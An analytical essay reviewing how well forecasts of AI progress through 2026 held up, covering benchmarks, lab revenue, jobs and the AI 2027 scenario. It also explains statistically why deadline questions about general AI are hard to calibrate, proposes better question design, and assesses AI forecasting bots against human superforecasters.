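Being closer to the true date doesn't guarantee a better score. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* records someone who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. None did, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. A forecaster who shared the researchers' view and gave 2025 a 2% chance would score 0.0004, which is almost perfect. Yet the first person was wrong by about nine months and the second by about 28 years. A question with a single early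 deadline rewards scepticism until the event happens, even if the sceptic is wrong about how far away it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a well-known bet on whether AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the result as a hit for Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16%, and Christiano had put it at 8%, almost the same as the tournament experts' 8.6%, so both men thought it unlikely. AI systems won gold in 2025 and earned perfect scores in July 2026. The perfect scores meant that one of Cotra's ten predictions, that AI would solve that year's hardest problem, came true.

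### Revenue and public attention

The AI Digest crowd expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Cotra, who finished third in the survey overall, forecast $17 billion. Both errors are large for a one-year forecast, especially from people who had been roughly right about benchmarks.

Part of the fault lies with the survey. It gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. Applied to the right starting figure, the same growth gives

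$$\$6.4\text{ billion}\times\frac{16}{4.7}\approx \$21.8\text{ billion}$$

The old figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest is a real underestimate, because revenue grew 4.8 times in the year.

Forecasts for 2026 have also mostly been too low, though by widely varying amounts. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed the figure that superforecasters had predicted for December. Cotra's median for the end of the year was $110 billion with xAI included, but she gave a 20% chance to $300 billion or more. Todd, by contrast, describes his median of $225 billion as the one forecast on which he may have been too optimistic.

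Sceptics made bigger mistakes. In a talk in November 2024, Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the large technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks these claims against the accounts. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 to $201 billion, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier. These figures refute the claim about growth, but they don't prove that AI caused the growth, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

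By contrast, AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the figure rose to only about 0.6%. Many respondents probably chose a small round number without much thought, but some expected far more than 2% because they thought AI would already be taking jobs.

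### Practical tasks

Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 are the best test of whether AI can complete ordinary projects from start to finish. She wrote an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her interim verdicts, which she reached with help from two AI models.

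| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (20%) | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not done, on track | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
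| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Her overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the numbers support this only if two doubtful cases, the visual novel and the mathematics paper, count as successes. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, four on easier tasks and one on a harder task. About 60% of the period had passed by mid-August, so at an even pace there should have been three by then. There were four if the doubtful cases count, which is a third faster than expected, and two if they don't, which is a third slower.

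The disagreement about the paper was over whether AI agents could write it alone. They had found proofs that a top journal might well publish, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough. AI has since solved hundreds more open problems, so the mathematics is well beyond what she had in mind, and only the quality of the writing is still in question.

The wedding-planning result is the more informative one about general AI. Each step, such as writing to caterers or keeping a guest list, looks easy for a current model, but Cotra called the whole task "very clearly far from" done, because lapses in reliability and judgement do damage in a long project with real people. She added that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which probably makes them easier for AI than most work.

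Forecasters had a similar experience with AI agents in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes the hope that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make them better at messier work. This training helped with such work much less than people had hoped. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that in 2025 computer-using assistants would appear but struggle to find many users, while coding agents would catch on.

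AI Digest's questions about danger depended on OpenAI's own ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do so for autonomy. It did both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which also happened. In the middle of the year, AI Digest planned to resolve the weapons question as ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April, but it eventually scored the question as Yes. It dropped a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI no longer rated persuasion.

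### Jobs and the claims of company leaders

Predictions that AI would do people's jobs fared worst. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. Three were about 2025 and came from heads of AI companies: Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth dates from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

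Grading these forecasts only as right or wrong leaves out how confident people were and what they meant. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, but didn't specify how to measure that share. jessicata graded the prediction false "in the relevant sense" and rejected counting lines, since a simple script can generate any number of them. jessicata considered the code that large technology companies actually adopt a much closer measure, while a reader guessed that Amodei meant economically useful code. AI's share could reach 90% in different years under these two measures.

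Most of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded erred in the same direction as those of the company leaders. Eight overestimated progress, including a claim that one AI agent would replace half of all office jobs within six months. One underestimated it, and one was partly right. The only correct one was Marcus's prediction that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. jessicata points out that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to believe in fast progress, so this sample can't represent forecasters in general.

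In 2025 Musk said that an AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, said that by then AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, both predictions look certain to fail. The researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. He was right if a 50% success rate is enough, but not if the standard is 80%.

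In early 2025, Anthropic expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes calling the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research or large parts of other office work.

People who predicted little economic change were right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and in October 2026 he found no large effect on output or employment. But AI use grew faster than expected. Most of the forecasters he compared himself with thought workers would use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

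The annual *State of AI Report* has a longer record of predictions about companies and governments. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which are graded the following year. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. With half credit, predictions about industry scored 75% and those about research 63%, while investment and geopolitics each scored 38% on only four predictions.

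The State of AI Report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was too early. The report grades its own predictions, though, and the latest results are hard to interpret. Half of the ten predictions from 2025 were partial hits, compared with 14% of all the earlier ones, so either the wording had made the predictions harder to settle or the grading had become more generous. The report also gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration.

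### Two scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a year-by-year story up to 2026. He correctly expected very large models that handle both text and images, popular chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and programs that improve their answers by reasoning in steps. He expected human-level play at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological zones, which hasn't happened in anything like the form he described. The story contains few numbers, so judgments of its accuracy depend partly on which passages readers focus on.

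The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of actual progress with the scenario's, so a score of 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the first AI company would reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

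Overall, the project found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the project first averaged within each category. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The original scenario also contained an error, because its published graph showed METR's 80% time horizon growing faster than the underlying model implied. The actual growth was 66% of the pace on the graph but 104% of the pace implied by the model.

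If progress had continued at 65%, the rapid automation of AI research that the scenario places in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Progress has since sped up, and by October Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario described the course of events that its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later, so progress could be slower than in the scenario without contradicting their probabilities.

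### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public most, AI experts less. He found that mainly the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and he suggests reading "six months" in their forecasts as six to 18 months.

Todd's claim fits very well for mathematics, revenue, and the benchmarks that general panels of experts and superforecasters predicted. It fits less well for the 2025 forecasts of people who follow AI closely. The AI Digest crowd was about right on benchmarks that year, while Cotra was too optimistic on nearly all of them and the AI Futures Project was too optimistic on several measures. The errors then changed direction. The project moved its expected dates for advanced AI later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that coding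 agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the project had expected. By the summer, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the dates slightly earlier again. Todd's 18 months therefore include most of a year in which close followers' forecasts were about right or slightly too fast, and a later period in which they were too slow.

Todd's rule about company leaders overestimates the accuracy of their forecasts about jobs. Amodei's claim about code had a window of three to six months and might well come true within Todd's longer one. But nothing suggests that AI will be able to do every screen-based job within months of Mostaque's deadline. The leaders' forecasts were more accurate about what AI can do in a test than about what employers would use it for.

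Reviews written before a deadline are also biased towards finding that forecasters were too slow, because an underestimate is clear as soon as AI exceeds it, while an overestimate can't be confirmed until the deadline passes. For example, a forecast of 32% by December is clearly wrong if AI scores 94% in September. Todd's revenue forecast and Cotra's birthday party forecast were both still open when Todd and Cotra reported on them, and either could prove too optimistic. Musk's superintelligence forecast also can't be counted as wrong until 1 January 2027.

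## Why dated forecasts of general capability are hard to calibrate

A forecaster can be right about how fast AI is improving and still do badly on a question about when general AI will arrive, because how the question resolves also depends on who runs the tests, how the judges read the wording, and which month a company releases a model. So few of these questions have resolved that forecasters have little chance to check whether events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

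### Many questions, few independent outcomes

When AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of benchmarks, mathematics and revenue can all turn out too low. A hundred AI questions that resolve in the same year therefore provide much less evidence about calibration than a hundred unrelated ones.

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would provide the same amount of information. Suppose there are *n* questions, the error on each has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is

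$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent questions it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Metaculus staff scored 64 yes-or-no questions about AI in 2023. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, those questions provided only as much information as about 4.7 independent questions (64/13.6). Adding more questions with the same correlation would hardly have helped, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/$\rho$, which here is five.

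Suppose a calibrated crowd is 75% confident in its favoured answer to every question. Over 64 independent questions, it would usually be right on between 64% and 86% of them. With only as much information as five independent questions provide, that range widens to roughly 35% to 100%, so an analyst could hardly ever show that a crowd was badly calibrated.

The pace of AI progress can also make a whole group of forecasters look skilled at once. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety, to which Sempere belongs, expected fairly rapid change from AI, while the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected much less. A few years of progress would make nearly everyone in one of these groups look good, Samotsvety if the progress was fast and the tournament's forecasters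 if it was slow.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. At 0.05, the 64 questions would be worth about 15 independent ones. Forecasts for 2025 were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, which suggests that the overall pace of AI isn't the only thing that determines results. Metaculus weights some questions in its tournaments for AI forecasters to counteract correlated outcomes. This keeps one cluster from dominating the ranking, but it can't add information.

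### Several things have to happen

The weakly general AI question requires one system to pass four tests. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. People who judge each test separately and find it likely can easily overestimate the chance of passing all four.

In practice the results are probably correlated, because a better model tends to do better on every test. Suppose the next model is equally likely to be strong, with a 99% chance on each test, or weaker, with an 81% chance on each. The average chance per test is still 90%, but the chance of passing all four rises to

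$$\frac{0.99^4 + 0.81^4}{2} \approx 70\%$$

If the model always passed all the tests or failed them all, the figure would be 90%.

A capable system still doesn't settle the question until somebody tests it and the judges accept the result. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance that a capable system will exist by some deadline. If it does, there is a 60% chance that somebody will run all the tests in time, and if they do, a 70% chance that the judges will accept the result. The chance of a Yes is then

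$$95\% \times 60\% \times 70\% \approx 40\%$$

A forecaster could be almost certain that AI will be good enough and still be right to bet that the question will resolve "no". The table shows how much changing one of the three figures changes the answer.

| Assumption | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 40% |
| Chance of a capable system is 99%, not 95% | 42% |
| Chance of testing is 90%, not 60% | 60% |
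| Chance of acceptance is 90%, not 70% | 51% |

Expertise in AI mostly helps with the first figure, which can't rise much further. A forecaster can get a better answer by finding out whether anybody plans to run the tests.

A forecast from another field has a similar chain. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance. Its reasons included the biology of more than 200 viruses, the time trials take and people's reluctance to use a daily nasal spray for a mild illness. It added that the US doesn't routinely count colds, so a real fall of more than 50% might be hard to demonstrate.

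Breaking an event into steps can also make a forecast too low. Forecasters may forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, a lab that has just built a capable system might be much keener to test it than labs are today. Forecasters may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. A developer's credible statement could settle the weakly general AI question without a public test. If there were a 20% chance of such a statement whenever nobody ran the tests, and the judges were just as likely to accept it, the chance of a Yes would be 95% × 68% × 70%, or about 45%.

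### One question, three answers

Forecasters may answer according to the spirit of a question, its wording, or how they expect the judges to rule. For example, three forecasters with identical views about AI might see a 90% chance that a system will have the intended ability by the deadline, but only a 20% chance that it will meet every written condition. They might also see a 60% chance that the judges will follow the spirit of the question rather than its exact wording.

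The person who forecasts the spirit of the question enters 90%, and the person who forecasts the wording enters 20%. The one who predicts the ruling enters

$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 62\%$$

Only a forecast of 62% gives the best expected score. The community prediction combines all three kinds of answer, and nobody knows how many forecasters give each kind or how many have read the criteria. If the question resolves No, an analyst can't tell whether somebody who said 90% was wrong about AI or about the judges. It would be easy to be wrong about the judges, since people disagree over pausing Montezuma's Revenge and over what counts as a silver Turing test.

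More precise wording narrows the gap, but it takes a lot of work. Sempere reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". Even a question about computing power per dollar has to specify the numerical precision and whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two, a choice that alone can double the answer. The price may also be unclear if a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a company that then spends the money on the investor's chips.

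Problems like these also affect ordinary short-range questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9%) in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, although the questions covered events only months away. Bot builders in the tournament reported that edge cases in the resolution criteria caused some catastrophic misses.

Forecasters can learn to predict rulings, and over many questions the lenient and strict ones should roughly balance. This makes rulings less of a problem for a platform's overall record, but it helps much less with general AI, where three people may make a single decision that determines the score of everyone who has forecast since 2020.

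### A few months can decide the result

Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 expected a system to qualify in 21 months, and the question's deadline was 24 months away. For the question to resolve Yes, progress would have needed to run at no less than 87.5% (21/24) of the expected pace. If the deadline had been five years away, 35% would have been enough. Few people can predict the pace of AI to within 12.5%. *AI 2027*, one of the more accurate scenarios, was about a third too fast for 2025.

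A company can cause the same kind of miss by delaying a release. If it finishes a qualifying model in November and announces it in February, a forecaster who predicted one by December was right about the technology but wrong on the question. Outsiders have little information about such delays, because the leading labs have unreleased models whose capabilities the public doesn't know.

A miss near a deadline doesn't show that a forecast was badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster's probability distribution for a capability's arrival date is normal, with a median three months before the deadline and a standard deviation of six months. The forecaster should give a 69% chance that it arrives by the deadline, and if such forecasts are well calibrated, the capability will arrive late 31% of the time.

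A date question is a more sensible way to score near misses than a deadline question, because it penalizes small errors less. Suppose the system could arrive one month before the deadline or one month after it. Under the logarithmic score, the later arrival lowers this forecaster's score by 0.81 points on the deadline question, because a 69% forecast has failed. It lowers the score by only 0.17 on the date question, because the forecaster's probability curve is almost as high in one month as in the other.

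### Progress on a curve

Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A straight line drawn through the early scores will usually be too low. Log-odds are a common way to allow for this. They convert a score *p* into

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is close in size to a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81), while a rise from 10% to 12% is much smaller (0.20). According to Todd, forecasts in early 2025 were too low partly because forecasters did not fully appreciate this.

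Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. The table continues that trend in percentage points and in log-odds.

| Time after reaching 4% | Straight line | Steady rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 42% |
| 3 years | 16% | 75% |
| 4 years | 20% | 93% |

On the same curve, the date depends heavily on the pass mark. At this pace, going from 90% to 99% would take another 20 months, so a question that requires a system to pass "reliably", without giving a number, can leave the date uncertain by well over a year.

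FrontierMath shows how far log-odds can help. The best score was 2% at the end of November 2024, 24% in late December and 40.7% at the end of 2025. It reached 94% in September 2026. A forecaster at the start of 2026 could have extended the trend in four ways, with these results for September:

| Start of the trend | Straight line | Steady rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, at 2% | 67% | 89% |
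| December 2024, at 24% | 53% | 55% |

Extrapolating in log-odds came close with the earlier starting date, but with the later one it was barely better than a straight line, because the curve is nearly straight in the middle. Moving the start by a few weeks changed the forecast by 34 points, since it determined whether the trend included the jump from OpenAI's o3 model. Todd had a related problem in early 2025 and often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

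A steady rise in the log-odds of a benchmark score isn't guaranteed to continue. Scores may level off well below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes, and the last few problems may require a different kind of ability. For general AI, there isn't even an agreed score to plot.

The date also depends on people's decisions, which don't follow a trend line. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who took AI trend lines seriously predicted capabilities well but did much worse on politics and culture. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. A Turing test with expert judges likewise depends on someone deciding to organise it.

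### Slow feedback, mostly from easier tasks

In ten years, a forecaster can make a prediction, see the result and adjust about 40 times with three-month questions, but only twice with five-year questions. Some habits learned from short questions may also be wrong for long ones. Sempere's example is expecting things to change more slowly than people think, which works well over a few months but may fail over ten years.

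A forecaster who treats rare events as impossible can score well for a long time. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who says 0% every year will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. There is about an even chance of no disaster in the first 34 years, since 0.98³⁴ is about 0.5.

The weakly general AI question also offers forecasters very few points because it closes in 2200. Sempere adds that platforms generally pay badly or not at all, so forecasting remains a hobby, and people often leave when their careers become more demanding. Many forecasters spend little time on each question. That may be enough for an election with good polls, but on a question about four unusual tests, forecasters who investigate the details have an advantage.

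Money can distort long-range forecasts in another way. If general AI made everybody rich, winning a bet on it would be worth less. Suppose a trader believes there is a 60% chance but values a dollar half as much if it happens. The highest price they should pay for a share that pays one dollar is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4} \approx 43 \text{ cents}$$

The market would then show 43%, although the trader believes the probability is 60%. This gap matters for questions about a transformed economy but hardly at all for the weakly general AI question, because a system could pass that question's four tests without changing the value of a dollar.

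Forecasters get feedback disproportionately from tasks that are easier for AI. Question writers prefer milestones that a judge can check, and developers can more easily train models on tasks with checkable results. Forecasters who see AI repeatedly beat forecasts on benchmark questions may then expect too much of it on long, messy projects, where success is harder to define and fewer questions have been resolved.

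The evidence on long-range forecasting is mixed. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, found in earlier research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. But Sempere also cites *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which experts had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect, on forecasts 25 years ahead. If only 7.6% of the events happened, forecasting 7.6% every time would have earned about the same score. Slow-moving political trends are also very different from recent AI progress.

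### Better questions

Question writers can reduce several of these problems by asking a series of short-dated questions. Suppose a platform asks ten questions about AI every quarter for five years. If errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each quarter and none between quarters, each set of ten provides as much information as 3.6 independent questions, and the 20 sets together provide as much as 71. If the platform asked all 200 questions at once and the same correlation of 0.2 applied to all of them, they would provide less information than five independent questions.

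The real benefit would be smaller, because a year of fast progress affects several quarters in a row. A series still lets people find and correct errors early. Sempere suggests creating the questions automatically from regularly updated data, such as benchmark scores or repeated surveys of researchers. But skill at predicting next quarter's score may be weak evidence of skill at predicting an event several years away.

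Conditional questions can separate a model's capability from the chance that anyone tests it. A platform might ask, "If somebody runs all four tests on a public model before July 2027, will it pass?" and annul the question if nobody does. However, developers are more likely to test a model that they expect to pass.

Suppose half of all models are ready for the tests, with a 95% chance of passing, and the other half have a 10% chance. Developers test 80% of the ready models and 20% of the others. The share of tested models that pass is

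$$\frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.95 + 0.5\times0.2\times0.10}{0.5\times0.8 + 0.5\times0.2} = 78\%$$

If developers tested every model, only about 53% would pass. The conditional forecast of 78% would be correct, but a reader who took it as the chance that a typical model can pass would overestimate that chance by about 25 percentage points. A question that named the model, or a rule for picking one, would avoid this error.

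Using several proxies makes a forecast less dependent on the quirks of one test. Sempere praises *Future Indices*, a report from CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University. The report combines answers to several overlapping questions about a vague concept into an index. If five proxies each measure general capability with the same amount of error, and those errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 23%. This gain is useful but modest, and forecasters have to answer five similar questions, which Sempere admits can be dull.

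The index also needs weights, and choosing them reopens part of the argument over definitions. An index is still better than a single test if it shows its components separately. Readers could then see, for instance, that forecasters expected AI to pass every academic test by 2027 but not to manage a long project alone.

**Judges who commit to rulings in advance** could help more. In the example with three answers, the forecaster who predicts the ruling enters 62% and should expect a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. If the judges announced beforehand whether they would be lenient, that person could enter 90% or 20% accordingly. The expected score would fall to

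$$0.6(0.9\times0.1)+0.4(0.2\times0.8)=0.118$$

That halves the expected score without anyone learning anything new about AI. Aguirre and two experts could do this for the weakly general AI question by publishing rulings on a few likely cases, such as a paused game or a model trained on more than ten SAT exams. The rulings would be unfair to some people who had already forecast under a different reading. But the panel will have to choose a reading eventually, and its choice will affect more forecasts the longer it waits.

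Funded tests would address the largest uncertainty in the earlier chain of probabilities, which is whether a capable system would be tested before the deadline. If testing were guaranteed, the chance of a Yes would rise from 40% to 66% (95% × 70%). A sponsor could hire expert judges and run the four tests on the leading public model every six months.

With regular tests, forecasters would also learn which test a system had failed and by how much. At present, a year without an announcement may only mean that nobody tried. The sponsor should announce the schedule before people forecast, because arranging a test changes the probability they are trying to estimate.

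Forecasting platforms can also ask what a respected group will predict a year from now, as Metaculus once did with its top forecasters. This gives people feedback within a year, but only on how well they predict opinions. A crowd could become very good at predicting what experts will say about general AI even if the experts remained wrong.

### Whether AI forecasters help

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In the Metaculus tournament that ran from January to April 2026, a team of ten bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals on 99 shared questions, with a margin of error from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. On a yes-or-no question, a 1.25-point gap means giving the correct answer about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the spring of 2025, when the professionals were clearly ahead, the gap was 20 points, which means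 about 18% less probability.

Wilson found no clear winner in the following season either. Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning the separate Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, at 15%, but a bot was in first place on 20 August. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI held five of the top ten places and withdrew an earlier judgement that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the leaderboard supports it. By November, Alexander had written that AI equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions.

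The evidence from another test, ForecastBench, is more disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone with minimal updating, although their usual method depends on discussion and updating.

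Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and most participants can see the crowd's forecast before giving their own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the crowd forecasts that participants could have copied. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 sets were worse than the copied forecast and none was demonstrably better. Superforecasters and the leading AI system came closest to beating the copied forecast.

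ForecastBench also runs its own simpler models with and without the crowd's forecast. On an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the crowd's forecast and 68.1 with it. Copying the crowd would have scored 70.9. The best systems do more research than these models, so the result doesn't show that the best systems merely copy the crowd. But it is a serious concern for forecasts of general AI, where people would want an AI forecaster to check the crowd's forecast.

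AI forecasters' skill on short-term questions may also not carry over to long-term questions about AI. The spring tournament's questions covered subjects such as car deliveries and petrol prices, and resolved within months. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Favouring the status quo is sensible for those subjects, but it may fail over longer periods and has often failed on AI.

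Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because forecasting methods that work in other fields seem to fail for AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI released its proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. A single miss at 5% can be bad luck, but this one fits a pattern of forecasts underestimating AI in mathematics.

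AI forecasters may also be weaker at conditional reasoning, which is necessary for forecasting a chain of requirements. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander's November article and found that the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute is working on a better measure.

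Agreement among AI forecasters isn't strong evidence that they are right. On the question about colds, a second system, from Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10% depending on how she read the ambiguous wording. Similar answers may come from good reasoning or from shared sources and models. In a survey after Metaculus's spring tournament, nine of the ten highest-ranked outside respondents had used GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts. If ten bots make errors with a correlation of 0.8, together they provide only as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

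The most promising use of AI forecasters is probably improving the questions. A forecast from FutureSearch took five minutes and cost Alexander $8. At that price, somebody could update forecasts for five definitions of general AI every month for $480 a year, without asking human volunteers to do tedious work. AI could also look for ambiguous cases before a question opens, and estimate separately whether a system will be capable, whether anybody will test it and how the judges will rule. When the question resolved, people could then see which estimate was wrong.
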